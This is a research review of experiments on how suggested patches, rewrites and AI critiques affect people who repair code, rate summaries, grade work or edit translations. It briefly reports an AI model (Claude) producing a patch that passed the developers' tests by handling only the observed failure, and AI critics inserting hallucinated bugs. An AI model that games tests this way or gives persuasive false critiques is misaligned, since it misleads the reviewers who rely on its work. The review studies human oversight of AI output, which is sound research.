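Compared with students who had no suggestion, students given deceptive patches submitted 21 more patches that passed the tests but were wrong. This increase was matched by seven fewer correct repairs, 12 fewer cases where the student submitted nothing, and two fewer patches that failed a test. So most of the change was from visible failures to hidden ones. That could matter a lot in practice, because a team knows that a bug without a patch still needs work, but may close the report on a bug whose patch passes every test.

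Correct suggestions also saved time. The average session lasted 24.9 minutes with no suggestion, 19.6 minutes with a correct patch from a tool and 16.6 minutes with the developers' repair. Deceptive patches saved hardly any time, and sessions with them averaged 23.5 minutes.

### What the "14,000%" figure means

Eladawy and colleagues report that a correct patch from a tool increased the odds of success by 14,000%, and that a deceptive one decreased them by 65%. These are changes in odds, not in success rates. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures:

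```
No suggestion:        15 / 25 = 0.6
Correct tool patch:   44 / 1  = 44
Deceptive patch:       8 / 32 = 0.25
```

A correct patch therefore multiplied the odds by about 73. A statistical model that also accounts for differences between students and between bugs gives a factor of about 140, hence the 14,000%. But the success rate was only about 2.6 times as high, rising from 37.5% to 97.8%.

Odds become very large when almost nobody fails. If one more of the 45 attempts with a correct tool patch had failed, the odds would have been 43 to 2, and the factor of 73 would have dropped to about 36, even though the success rate would have fallen by only two percentage points.

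For deceptive patches, the success rate fell by slightly less than half, from 37.5% to 20%. The raw odds of success fell by 58%, and the model's estimate of that fall is 65%. The drop was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so it could be due to chance. The increase in wrong patches that passed the tests was much too large to be plausibly due to chance.

The success rates are more useful than the odds for estimating how reliable a repair tool needs to be. Suppose a share *p* of its suggestions are correct and the rest are deceptive. If people respond as these students did, then:

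```
Correct repairs               = 0.978p + 0.20(1 − p)
Wrong repairs that pass tests = 0.675(1 − p)
```

Without suggestions, the two rates were 37.5% and 15%. The tool would therefore increase the number of correct repairs if more than about 22% of its suggestions were correct, but it would increase the number of hidden wrong repairs unless at least 78% were correct. Between those two values, a team would fix more bugs but would also more often believe it had fixed a bug when it hadn't. This is a rough estimate, since people who used a tool every day would probably learn how far to trust it.

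### Recognising a wrong patch

On a scale from 0 to 10, the students rated the quality of the deceptive patches at 6.05 on average, compared with 8.75 for the tools' correct patches. One student described a deceptive patch as "treating symptoms rather than disease". But most people who received a deceptive patch still submitted a wrong repair that passed the tests. They may have preferred a doubtful patch to nothing because they had a time limit and no better idea.

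Understanding the bug seems to have helped students judge the suggested patches. After each session, the students explained what had caused the bug. They failed to show that they understood it in 27 of the 89 cases with a correct suggestion (30%), and in 30 of the 40 cases with a deceptive one (75%). In those cases, they submitted the suggestion itself 74% of the time if it was correct and 77% of the time if it was deceptive, so they apparently couldn't tell good patches from bad ones. Eladawy and colleagues do not report how often students without a suggestion failed to show understanding, so it isn't clear whether deceptive patches confused students or just didn't help them understand the bug.

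Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, came closer to measuring how a reviewer judges a patch. They gave 20 people from graduate software engineering classes eight bugs to repair, and 12 of the 20 received reports from one of three repair tools. Whenever a report included a patch, the person had to judge whether it was correct. Participants were right about 21 of 23 correct patches but only five of 21 wrong ones, although they spent longer on the wrong ones (10.3 minutes on average, compared with 7.3).

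So people accepted 91% of the correct patches and 76% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.65 and a c of about −1.04 by the formulas in the previous section. They could tell the patches apart to some extent, but they strongly tended to accept both kinds. The counts are small, and one of the tools often gave people several patches at once, in a compiled form that is hard to read. The estimate also covers only the acceptance of patches, and a reviewer might be more or less willing to accept the flag that comes with one.

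Zhang and colleagues also found that people submitted correct repairs in 16 of 23 cases (70%) when they had only a list of suspicious locations, in 28 of 31 cases (90%) when they had a correct patch, and in 23% of cases when they had wrong patches. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern, but this result is weaker evidence about the effect of the patches because the repair tools succeeded on some bugs and failed on others, so the people with correct patches may also have had easier bugs.

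Eladawy and colleagues found no significant relationship between programming experience and success, speed or the ability to recognise deceptive patches. In the 2014 experiment, participants with more Java experience made more correct repairs overall, but patches affected them much as they affected the others. The more experienced participants' success rate was 60% when they were given only the method name, 76% with a high-quality patch and 45% with a low-quality one.

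These studies may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit from experience. They also tested general experience rather than knowledge of the program. Tao and colleagues avoided people who knew the buggy code, and the students in the 2024 study were not the original developers. Someone who has maintained a program for years may be much better at spotting a patch that is wrong for it.

### Choosing among several patches

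Cambronero and colleagues tested what happens when people receive several patches for the same bug. They gave 12 doctoral students at MIT two bugs each in C programs. Everyone saw the exact line that contained the bug. Half also saw five patches from a repair tool called Prophet. All five changed that line and passed the tests, but only one was correct.

The people with patches didn't make noticeably more correct repairs than the others and weren't noticeably faster. Of the 12 repairs they submitted, seven were unmodified Prophet patches, one was a modified Prophet patch, and four were their own work. Most of the patches they chose were wrong.

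One reason was that they avoided patches that made large changes. One of the two bugs was in a function in PHP, a programming language, that compares parts of two pieces of text. The function sometimes shortened the comparison when it should not have done. PHP's developers fixed this by deleting the three lines responsible, and Prophet's correct patch achieved the same result in a strange way:

```
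- if (len > s1_len - offset) {
+ if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !(1)) {
      len = s1_len - offset;
  }
```

In C, `!(1)` is always false, so the second line prevents the third from running. The patch is correct, but it looks like a mistake. On average, people spent only about 3% of their time on the patches that disabled code this way, including the correct patch for this bug.

They also relied on uninformative tests. In five of the 12 submissions, the person tried one patch, saw that it passed the tests, and made no further changes, although participants had been told in the instructions that all the patches passed. In the terms of the previous section, passing had a likelihood ratio of 1, because a wrong patch was as certain to pass as the correct one.

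Programmers spent 21% of their time looking at the patches and most of the rest trying to understand the program. This is sensible when someone has to repair unfamiliar code, but it left them little time to compare five patches. They compared them by placing files side by side or switching between them.

There are several possible reasons why these results are less favourable to patches than those of the 2014 and 2024 experiments:

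- Four of the five patches were wrong, so even someone who took the patches seriously had a good chance of choosing badly. In the other two experiments, each person saw only one patch per bug.
- The comparison group already knew the exact line. The comparison group in 2014 knew only the method, and the students without a suggestion in 2024 had to work out the location from the failing tests, so a patch gave people in those experiments more new information.
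- The bugs required people to understand what the program was meant to do. Most of the bugs in the 2014 experiment were crashes with fairly standard repairs.
- With six people in each group and only two bugs, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

The second difference is especially important for AI review because a flag usually already gives the flaw's location. The large benefit of correct patches in the 2024 experiment therefore probably overstates what a patch would add to a flag.

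### Tools for comparing patches

Some researchers have tried to make patches easier to check rather than more accurate. In *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid*, Liang, Ji and colleagues describe InPaFer, a tool that compares what the candidate patches change and how the program runs with each of them, then turns the differences into yes-or-no questions. A question might be whether a certain method needs to change, or whether a certain line should run during the failing test. Each answer removes the patches that are inconsistent with it.

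In the first experiment, 30 computer science students worked on four bugs. For each bug, ten students had no patches, ten had a list of patches, and ten had the same list with InPaFer. The table shows how many students in each group repaired each bug.

| Bug | Patches on the list | No patches | List of patches | List with InPaFer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26, of which 4 correct | 1 | 9 | 10 |
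| 2 | 48, of which 1 correct | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 8, none correct | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 24, none correct | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | | 24 | 28 | 39 |

Having a correct patch in the list did not reliably predict whether the list helped. All the patches for the third bug were wrong, but they contained part of the correct code, and one student said they showed which method to use. The patches for the fourth bug contained meaningless code, and only half of the students who saw them fixed the bug, while everyone without patches fixed it. A wrong patch can therefore still be useful if the person treats it as a clue.

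InPaFer helped overall even on the two bugs with no correct patch. Students repaired them 19 times out of 20 with InPaFer, 13 times with the plain list and 15 times with no patches. InPaFer's questions may have helped because answering them requires thinking about what the program should do, rather than whether a patch looks reasonable. One student had no idea about the second bug at first but gradually came to understand it by answering questions.

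A second experiment compared InPaFer with a ranked list of suspicious lines. The 20 participants, including eight professional developers, made 37 correct repairs in 40 attempts with InPaFer and 27 with the list. This is again close to comparing flags with and without fixes, but only one group had a special tool, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the patches themselves.

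Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Why It's Correct*, tested a newer tool called iFix, which groups similar patches and displays a table of the values the program calculates under each one. In one of their bugs, a statistical function multiplied the sizes of two samples and used the result in a larger calculation. With 1,500 numbers in each sample, the larger calculation exceeded the maximum for Java's standard integer type and came out negative. The correct patch stored the first result as a type with a far higher maximum. One of the wrong patches replaced the multiplication with a formula that gave a much smaller answer. Both patches passed the tests. iFix's table showed that a value which should have been positive was negative in the original program, which could help someone recognise the real problem and see which patch addressed it.

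The participants, 20 students and eight professional developers, each worked on three bugs. They used iFix for one bug and InPaFer for another, and inspected the patches for the third without either tool. Each list contained between seven and 33 patches that passed the tests, including a correct one.

| Method | Chose the correct patch (of 28) | Average time | Felt confident in the patches (of 28) |
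|---|---|---|---|
| iFix | 28 | 7.5 minutes | 21 |
| InPaFer | 26 | 11.1 minutes | 10 |
| Neither tool | 20 | 11.8 minutes | 7 |

InPaFer saved less time than in the earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was because their patches came from a newer repair tool based on machine learning, and many differed only slightly. Even after people had answered all of InPaFer's questions, an average of 8.5 patches per bug remained. Methods of checking patches may therefore need to change as repair tools improve.

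These results suggest that people judge patches better when they can see what each patch does. But every list in the iFix experiment contained a correct patch, so the task was to find the best candidate. A reviewer with a single suggested fix has to consider that it may be incorrect.

### From repairing bugs to judging flags

Every bug in these experiments was real, so they cover only two of the four cases from the shop example, a real flaw with a right fix and a real flaw with a wrong one. None of them tested the argument that a neat patch lowers people's threshold for accepting flags and so persuades them to confirm spurious ones. The participants also knew there was a bug to repair, so the sensible response to a patch that seemed wrong was to look for a better one, whereas a reviewer with a spurious flag needs to realise that there is nothing to repair.

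Programmers who fail to repair a bug may also still judge correctly that it exists. The 27 students who submitted wrong patches after seeing a deceptive one would all have been correct to say that the original program had a bug. If they had only needed to confirm or reject a flag, the deceptive patch might have done no harm, or might even have helped. The results apply more directly when a reviewer also has to decide whether a patch fixes the problem.

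Another limitation is that the repair tools are old. They generally presented code without a fluent explanation, and the code was sometimes as odd as Prophet's `!(1)`. A patch from a current language model usually looks more natural and can come with a convincing explanation of why it works. This might make correct patches easier to verify and wrong ones harder to notice. Language models can still produce deceptive fixes. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a patch by Claude that passed all the developers' tests by handling only the failure they had observed.

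No published study yet seems to have repeated these experiments with patches from a current language model. The nearest studies gave people a chatbot to consult. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports an experiment in which programmers debugged code with or without GPT-4o mini. Software then tried to prove mathematically that each repair met the program's specification, which is a much stricter check than a set of tests. The programmers without the model did as well or better on most measures. However, the model helped complete novices with simple bugs, and experts in the programming language sometimes reached the solution faster with it. The paper also describes a "hallucination loop", in which a reasonable-looking suggestion sends the programmer in a fruitless direction. The sample was small, and GPT-4o mini was a modest model at the time.

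*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a larger experiment, in which 60 freelance developers will repair security flaws with and without a language model. The researchers will run hidden security tests on the final submissions. They expect the model to make developers faster but to lead to more "fake fixes", which pass the visible functional tests but leave the program insecure.

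Their pilot study, with eight doctoral students and GPT-4o mini, did not show this. The students submitted 16 repairs with the model and 16 without it. Two of the repairs made without the model were fake fixes, compared with none of those made with it. Half of the repairs made with the model passed all the security tests, compared with 44% of those made without it. Repairs took an average of 13.8 minutes with the model and 15.6 minutes without. These differences are too small to support a conclusion either way. The students also had to find the flaw themselves, so even the full experiment will measure how an AI assistant affects the whole task, rather than the effect of adding a patch to a flag.

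## Experiments in which people rate, grade or review work with suggested corrections

The programmers in the repair experiments knew from the start that there was a bug. People who rate, grade or review work have to decide for themselves what is wrong with it and how much that matters, which makes their task closer to that of someone judging an AI system's flags. But none of the experiments described here compared a flag alone with the same flag plus a suggested fix, so they provide only indirect evidence about what the fix adds.

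### Raters with an AI critic

In the main experiment by Saunders and colleagues, paid raters read summaries that each answered a question about a longer text, and wrote as many different criticisms of each summary as they could. Some raters worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from an AI model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. These raters could click a button to copy a critique into their list and then edit it.

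The raters with AI help gave about 50% more criticisms than unaided raters. On summaries written by the model itself, the share that received any criticism rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The aided raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied. They copied about as many critiques as unaided raters found, which implies that they wrote about half as many of their own. That may be harmless if the AI had already covered the flaws they would have found, but it could also mean that they searched less.

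The raters may have accepted critiques that were wrong, so more criticisms and lower ratings don't show that they judged better. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries with a hidden flaw. The writers knew the flaw, so they could say whether each rater had found it. Raters found it 45% of the time with AI help and 27% of the time without. The writers also judged the raters' other criticisms, and overall they considered 71% of criticisms valid with AI help and 73% without.

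So raters found more real flaws with the help, and their accuracy hardly changed. But because they made more criticisms overall, they also made more mistakes. The average number of valid criticisms per misleading summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the percentages imply that the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Whether the extra valid criticisms outweigh the extra invalid ones depends on how a rater's mistakes affect the final score.

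The raters did not see corrected summaries, but some critiques were close to corrections. Most of the model's critiques were about omissions. A rater who reads that a summary should have mentioned the story's video game setting already knows how to fix it. Attaching a rewritten summary would probably add little for omissions like this. It might add more when a critique disputes a claim without giving the correct version.

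McAleese and colleagues tested similar help on AI-written code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed programs and wrote critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each program. In the assisted condition, the contractor's form already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often left these comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added their own.

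Contractors using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but their critiques also contained more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. CriticGPT's own critiques contained even more of both, so the contractors had removed some of the bad comments but missed others.

Another test came closer to measuring the raters' verdicts. McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly unrelated to code, that one rater had already marked as flawless. When the critic flagged a problem in one of these answers, a person reviewed the answer with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate comparison without critiques, a second rater rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

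Selection probably explains part of that difference, because the 24% covers only the answers in which the critic claimed to have found something, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. The comparison also has no independent record of which answers contained a flaw, so a persuasive but false critique would raise the 24% just as a correct one would.

CriticGPT's comments sometimes recommended a fix in prose, as in the file path example, but McAleese and colleagues did not compare comments with and without recommended fixes. Their results, like those for summaries, support giving raters critiques but don't show whether a correction makes a critique more useful or just more persuasive.

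### Why a better rewrite does not show better judgement

Saunders and colleagues used corrections to improve the model's answers rather than to help raters. The model wrote several critiques of its own summary, picked the one it rated most helpful, and rewrote the summary to address it. Because some summaries needed no correction, the model also scored how likely each version was to contain flaws, so that the original could be chosen over the rewrite.

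For comparison, the model also rewrote summaries without any critique. Both methods improved large models' summaries but had little or no effect on those of small models. Critique-based rewrites seemed better than the others only when the model had chosen the critique from several candidates. When the model wrote eight rewrites without a critique and picked the best, the result was possibly better than a critique-based rewrite.

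A model can improve a summary without identifying what was wrong with it, so the quality of a rewrite is a poor measure of whether the model's flag was right.

People's preference for a rewrite over the original is an even poorer measure of whether a rater who sees the rewrite would judge the original correctly. Suppose a summary deserves 6 out of 7, and an AI flags the omission of a minor character and attaches a rewrite that is better written throughout. The rater may give the original a 4 because it now looks clumsy, even though the omission barely matters. With another summary, the rewrite may reveal a serious omission that the rater had missed, and a 4 may be the right score. People would prefer the rewrite in both cases, so their preference doesn't show whether it helped the rater. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask people to score the original summary with and without the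 rewrite, then compare their scores with a reliable one.

There is also reason to think that rewrites could help. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw. The results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they did not express in critiques. If some of that knowledge affects how a model rewrites an answer, the rewrite may reveal a flaw that the critique omits or describes badly, as in Jin and Chen's digit-counting example.

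### The same repairs for graders and students

In *A Feasibility Study of Using Automated Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments* (2017), Yi, Ahmed and colleagues tested automatically generated repairs on both graders and students. They started with 661 incorrect programs from an introductory C course at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur. Four existing repair tools could fix only 31% of the programs, partly because many of the programs failed most of their tests. Yi and colleagues raised the share to 57% by also accepting *partial repairs*, which must pass every test the original program passed and at least one that it failed.

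Suppose a student's program should print the larger of two numbers, `a` and `b`, but always prints `a`. If one of the tests uses the numbers 3 and 8, a tool could produce this partial repair:

```
  int larger = a;
+ if (a == 3) { larger = b; }
  printf("%d", larger);
```

The repaired program prints 8 for that test, but it would still be wrong for 4 and 9, because the condition should have been `b > a`. An experienced programmer can see at once that the repair is in the right place but has the wrong condition, while a beginner may spend several minutes wondering why the number 3 matters.

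In the grading experiment, 37 teaching assistants marked 43 incorrect programs by how close each was to a correct one. One group saw repairs for about half of the programs, and the other group saw repairs for the rest. Afterwards, half of the graders said the repairs had been useful and half said they had not.

| Graders | Average time without repairs | Average time with repairs | Median without repairs | Median with repairs |
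|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 174 seconds | 135 seconds | 151 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Called the repairs useful | 155 seconds | 125 seconds | 121 seconds | 127 seconds |
| Called the repairs not useful | 191 seconds | 145 seconds | 167 seconds | 145 seconds |

With repairs, the average grading time fell by 22%, but the median fell by only 11%. Grading times also varied much less, so much of the saving seems to have come from programs that would otherwise have taken a very long time to grade. Graders who called the repairs useless saved more time on average than those who called them useful, so a person's opinion of a suggested fix may be a poor guide to how much it helped them. Yi and colleagues reported no significance tests for these differences, so chance may explain some of them.

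The repairs had no obvious overall effect on the marks. On a scale from 0 to 20, the marks given with and without repairs differed by no more than one point for 22 of the 43 programs, and by no more than two points for 30. The other 13 differed by more than two points, which could matter to a student. An instructor who had not seen the repairs also marked the programs, and all three sets of marks followed a broadly similar pattern. But Yi and colleagues gave no overall measure of which group came closer to the instructor's marks, so the experiment shows that the repairs made grading faster but not that they made it more accurate.

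In a bonus exercise, 263 students each tried to fix an incorrect program that another student had written. The 123 who saw a repair, displayed as a comment around the relevant lines, tended to take longer than the 140 who did not.

Yi and colleagues think the graders did better because they could generalise from repairs that were too closely tied to the tests, while beginners found such repairs distracting. The graders' survey answers support this. When asked what the suggested repairs still needed, they most often mentioned changes to the condition of an `if` statement or a loop. They had noticed the repairs' limitations and could still use them as clues.

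The graders and students also had different tasks. A grader has to work out what is wrong and how serious it is, and even a poor repair may help a lot with that by pointing to the right line. A student has to produce a working program, so the same repair leaves most of the work undone. The experiment can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of expertise, because the graders were experts and the students were beginners. Repair quality must matter too, since correct patches helped programmers a great deal in the earlier repair experiments.

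All the graded programs were incorrect, so the graders never had to reject a spurious flag. The comparison group had no automatic flags. Highlighting the suspicious lines without showing repairs might have saved graders as much time, and would not have risked suggesting a wrong condition.

### Translation reviewers who accept or reject edits

In translation, a suggested edit often both flags an error and corrects it. Lin, Kovacs and colleagues studied a model that corrects translations written by people (*Automatic Correction of Human Translations*, 2022). Nine professional translators reviewed German translations of marketing text for ASICS, a sportswear company. A typical suggestion added the hyphen in "ASICS-Laufschuh" (ASICS running shoe).

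Each translator reviewed 74 sentences, and the model had suggestions for 57 of them. The software showed any available suggestions for a random half of the sentences and hid them for the other half. Translators had to accept or reject each suggestion before making any other change to the sentence, and they accepted 79% of the suggestions.

The table gives medians for the sentences that had a suggestion, all adjusted for sentence length. Typing is the number of characters the reviewer inserted or deleted by hand. Distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the original translation into the final one.

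| Suggestion | Review time per character | Typing per character | Distance per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 361 milliseconds | 0.0625 | 0.0347 |
| Shown | 367 milliseconds | 0 | 0.0185 |
| Shown and accepted | 328 milliseconds | 0 | 0.0176 |
| Shown and declined | 841 milliseconds | 0.0625 | 0.0426 |

Reviewers typed significantly less when they could see the suggestions but did not finish significantly faster, which suggests that the tool saved them some typing but not much reading. The median distance was lower with suggestions, but the difference was far from significant, so there is no good evidence that the suggestions affected how much reviewers changed the translations.

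One reviewer's comments help to explain this. After noticing several incorrect suggestions, the reviewer took longer to check the others, and still had to read each sentence in full for errors the tool had missed. Reviewers spent more than twice as long on sentences where they declined a suggestion as on those where they accepted one. Lin and colleagues think incorrect suggestions distracted reviewers and slowed them down. That is plausible, although the tool may also have made more mistakes on sentences that were hard to review anyway.

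A tenth translator ranked the nine versions of each sentence by quality. The median rank was 1 when the reviewer had seen the suggestion and 2 when the software had hidden it, a statistically significant improvement. This is the best evidence among these experiments that suggested edits improved reviewed work, but it rests on one person's judgement. That person had also reviewed the reference translations for the same company, and the model had learned from corrections to ASICS text. Lin and colleagues chose this translator to measure consistency with the company's conventions, so the ranking partly measures how well the suggestions led reviewers to follow the company's style.

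None of the nine reviewers had worked on ASICS material before, although they could consult earlier sentences. One said that a translator who is new to a client often has to research or guess whether the client wants hyphens. A suggested edit can supply the client's preference, which even careful reading of the sentence would not reveal.

The 79% acceptance rate doesn't show whether the reviewers were too trusting. On the larger ASICS test set, about 57% of the model's edits matched the corrections in the reference translations. The other edits were not necessarily wrong, because there may be several good ways to correct a sentence. To measure how well the reviewers told good suggestions from bad ones, someone would have had to judge each suggestion independently and then check which ones the reviewers accepted.

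Three reviewers also said that such a tool could make them more aware of the kinds of error to look for, especially in repetitive text they would otherwise read quickly. A suggested fix might therefore help people find similar flaws, even if it distracts them from other kinds.

### Teaching assistants who review AI feedback

Two trials recorded what teaching assistants did with AI-written feedback before students saw it. The AI commented on the students' work but did not edit it, so a teaching assistant who accepted a comment endorsed the criticism and its wording, and the student still had to make the correction. Some comments were instructions, but many were only guiding questions, which are closer to flags than to suggested fixes.

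The first trial took place in a graded C programming session with 185 students at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur. *Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback* (Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the teaching assistants received draft comments from an AI system based on GPT-4 Turbo. They could approve, delete or change them and add their own.

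About 9% of the AI's feedback contained hallucinations, but the assistants never deleted an AI comment, and only one edited any of the feedback. They added their own comments to about 83% of the responses, so they were usually doing more than approving the AI's feedback. They may have looked for what the AI had left out without checking what it had included. In terms of automation bias, that would protect students from omission errors but not from commission errors.

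The numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion about whether the assistants were careless. Those with AI drafts handled only 22 requests for help, so a hallucination rate of 9% would have given them about two bad responses to catch.

An expert still rated the assisted feedback as more accurate and helpful than feedback from assistants working alone. The drafts did not make the assistants faster, and those given drafts of guiding questions took significantly longer than those given no drafts. Students whose assistants had more direct AI drafts needed more attempts than students whose assistants worked alone, although only five students were in that group. Ahmed and colleagues think length and directness were part of the reason. The AI's feedback averaged 129 words and tended to cover every mistake, while unaided assistants averaged 13 words about the next step and sometimes gave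 away the answer.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial in an economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The system, FeedbackWriter, used GPT-4o to check essays against a detailed list of requirements, such as explaining that both buyers and sellers bear the burden of a tax. For each requirement, it highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement, and drafted a comment for the student. The teaching assistant could reverse the judgement with one click. The box for the final comment stayed empty until the teaching assistant wrote a comment or inserted a suggestion.

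The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed the other 2,747 (11.3%). The logs can't show how many of the kept judgements the assistants had checked. In interviews, the assistants said that they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's judgement, and that the AI caught mistakes they had overlooked.

A separate check allows a rough estimate of how many errors the assistants may have missed. A human expert assessed 60 of the essays against the same requirements, and GPT-4o agreed with 84.6% of the expert's 2,100 judgements. If the expert was right and the same error rate applied throughout the trial, about 15% of GPT-4o's judgements were wrong. Even if every reversal by the assistants was correct, about 4% of all the judgements would still have been wrong. The true figure could be higher if some reversals were mistakes, or lower if the expert made mistakes.

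The assistants reversed more than four of the AI's judgements per essay on the first assignment but fewer than one on the second. Growing complacency is an unlikely explanation, because each assistant used the AI version for only one of the two assignments. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer requirements on the second assignment, which made the AI's judgements more accurate. If they are right, the assistants were adjusting to the AI's quality, as careful reviewers should.

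The assistants were also selective with the draft comments. Of the 6,121 comments they wrote, 51.3% began as an AI suggestion and 22.2% as a stock comment from an earlier semester. They edited about 18% of the AI suggestions they inserted, close to the share of copied critiques that the summary raters edited. This low rate does not by itself show that they accepted suggestions uncritically, because they had already chosen which ones to use. They often added a hint when the AI's question was too vague or a student had nearly met a requirement.

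Different assistants also gave more consistent scores when they used FeedbackWriter. They may have been applying the requirements more accurately, as some of them believed, but anchoring to the same AI judgements would also make their scores more consistent. Grading took about as long with the AI as without it.

The students who received AI-assisted feedback improved their essays more, and their final drafts scored about five percentage points higher. However, GPT-4o produced those scores using the same method that generated the AI's judgements in FeedbackWriter, so the scores might favour students whose feedback had followed the AI's interpretation of the requirements. The groups did not differ significantly on a later test, which people marked without knowing which feedback each student had received.

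The two systems also differed in what happened when an assistant did nothing. The Kanpur assistants started with the AI's comments already in the draft, so a bad comment stayed unless they removed it. The Michigan assistants had to act to include a comment, but a wrong judgement stayed unless they changed it. This may partly explain why the Kanpur assistants never deleted anything, although they were also helping students during a live session and their software had no detailed list of requirements.

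## Experiments with wrong suggestions and with the effort of rejecting them

The teaching assistants in Kanpur graded only faulty programs, and the programmers in the repair experiments worked only on real bugs. Neither group saw a tool flag something correct and suggest a change. Spelling and grammar checkers often do this, so experiments with writers come closest to testing spurious flags with suggested fixes.

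### Corrections to text that was already right

Microsoft Word sometimes flags a correct word and suggests a harmful edit. For example, it has underlined "regression" in "Multiple regression was run" and proposed "regressions". If the writer accepts, Word then flags "was", which no longer fits the plural subject, and accepting the second fix produces "Multiple regressions were run". That sentence is grammatical, but it describes several analyses instead of one use of a statistical method called multiple regression.

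Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the Katz Business School, and his colleagues asked 65 students to improve a business letter in Word, 37 with its checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five real errors that the checker flagged, five correct passages that it flagged by mistake, and five real errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The researchers divided the students into a stronger and a weaker group by their verbal scores on university admission tests.

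The checker helped both groups with the errors it flagged correctly and brought the weaker students up to the level of the stronger ones. But both groups did much worse on correct passages when the checker flagged them, and verbal skill made no detectable difference there. On the errors the checker missed, the stronger students did far better than the weaker ones when it was off. The stronger students left about twice as many of these errors in the letter with the checker on, and lost their advantage.

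The San Mateo Daily Journal reported total errors for the 33 undergraduates in the experiment. Without the checker, those with higher verbal scores made five errors on average and those with lower scores made 12.3. With the checker, the averages were 16 and 17. These last two averages are higher than the 15 test items in the letter, so they must include something else, perhaps new mistakes the students introduced while editing.

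Skilled writers therefore had the least to gain from the checker's correct flags, but about as much to lose as other writers from its spurious ones. If the same is true of code review, expertise would not protect reviewers against a spurious flag with a plausible patch. But the experiment compared writers with and without the checker, so it can't separate the harm caused by the wavy line from the harm caused by the proposed replacement.

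A flag can cause unnecessary edits even when it comes with no replacement text. In *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues studied American eighth-graders who wrote essays about the physics of roller coasters. A program called PyrEval checked each essay for six important ideas and gave the student a chart of which ones it had found and which seemed to be missing. The chart also showed the program's estimated accuracy for each idea, and the students knew that the feedback might be wrong.

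In a sample of 60 students, PyrEval flagged 105 ideas as missing, but 24 of them were in the essays. (The paper calls these 24 cases false negatives because it counts finding an idea as a positive result.) The students revised the flagged idea in 22 of the 24 cases (92%). The paper's overall figures imply that they did so for only about 58 of the 81 ideas that really were missing (72%).

The students responded to spurious flags at least as readily as to real ones. One likely reason is that expanding on an idea already in an essay is easier than adding one the student has forgotten or never understood. These unnecessary edits may have done little harm, since a second sentence about a correct idea rarely spoils an essay. They would count as successes under Google's measure, which is based only on whether people acted on a flag.

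A suggested fix could hardly have made these students accept more of the spurious flags, but it might have helped them with the 23 or so missing ideas they left out. Reviewers with more reason to resist a flag might respond differently, because these students were supposed to use the feedback and did not have to decide whether the program was right.

PyrEval also credited students with 67 ideas that were not in their essays, and the students revised only 15 of these. This resembles what happened to the errors that Word missed, although Dey and colleagues had no comparison group without feedback.

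*The Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Feedback and Students' Responses to It* (Lavolette, Polio and Kahng, 2015) reports an experiment in which 32 adults learning English each wrote four essays over a semester using Criterion. This program usually shows where an error is and explains the grammar, but only sometimes gives the correct form. About 75% of its flags were correct, and the students responded to 73% of the correct ones. Half of the students received the feedback immediately and half later, but the delay made no difference to how often they responded.

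Lavolette and colleagues also summarise a 2011 study by Li and colleagues of how students responded when Criterion flagged errors in articles such as "a" and "the". The students corrected 37% of the errors by following the program's suggestions and ignored 31%. They tried and failed to correct another 12%, and removed the remaining 20% by changing what they wrote. A suggested fix would most clearly help with the failed attempts. It might also discourage writers from dropping a sentence just to remove a flag.

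### Reviewers who edit a machine's answer

Some tools supply a complete answer for the reviewer to edit instead of only marking a few words. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied this with grammatical labelling in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. In this task, a person or program records each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and the relation between the two. In one draft, "help" in "you need help" was labelled as a verb. The reviewer changed the label to noun and marked "help" as the object of "need".

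The participants were five MIT students with two months of training and five months of experience in this work. They labelled 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two others each reviewed the output of a different labelling program, or *parser*. The reviewers did not know whether a draft came from a person or a parser. To approve a word, they had to delete a mark on its line, so they could not approve it by doing nothing.

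Each sentence therefore had three finished versions, one based on a person's draft and two on parsers' drafts. If the drafts had no influence, each parser would score about the same against all three. The table shows how often each parser's output matched the finished versions on both the dependency and the relation.

| Parser | Version based on a person's draft | Version based on its own draft | Version based on the other parser's draft |
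|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| RBG | 82.1% | 87.9% | 84.9% |

The reviewers of Turbo's drafts changed its answers for about 11% of the words. They would have had to change about 18% to match the version based on a person's draft. Some of this gap is ordinary disagreement, since two people who labelled news articles from scratch agreed on only 88% of the words. But such disagreement does not explain why each parser scored best against the version that started from its own draft.

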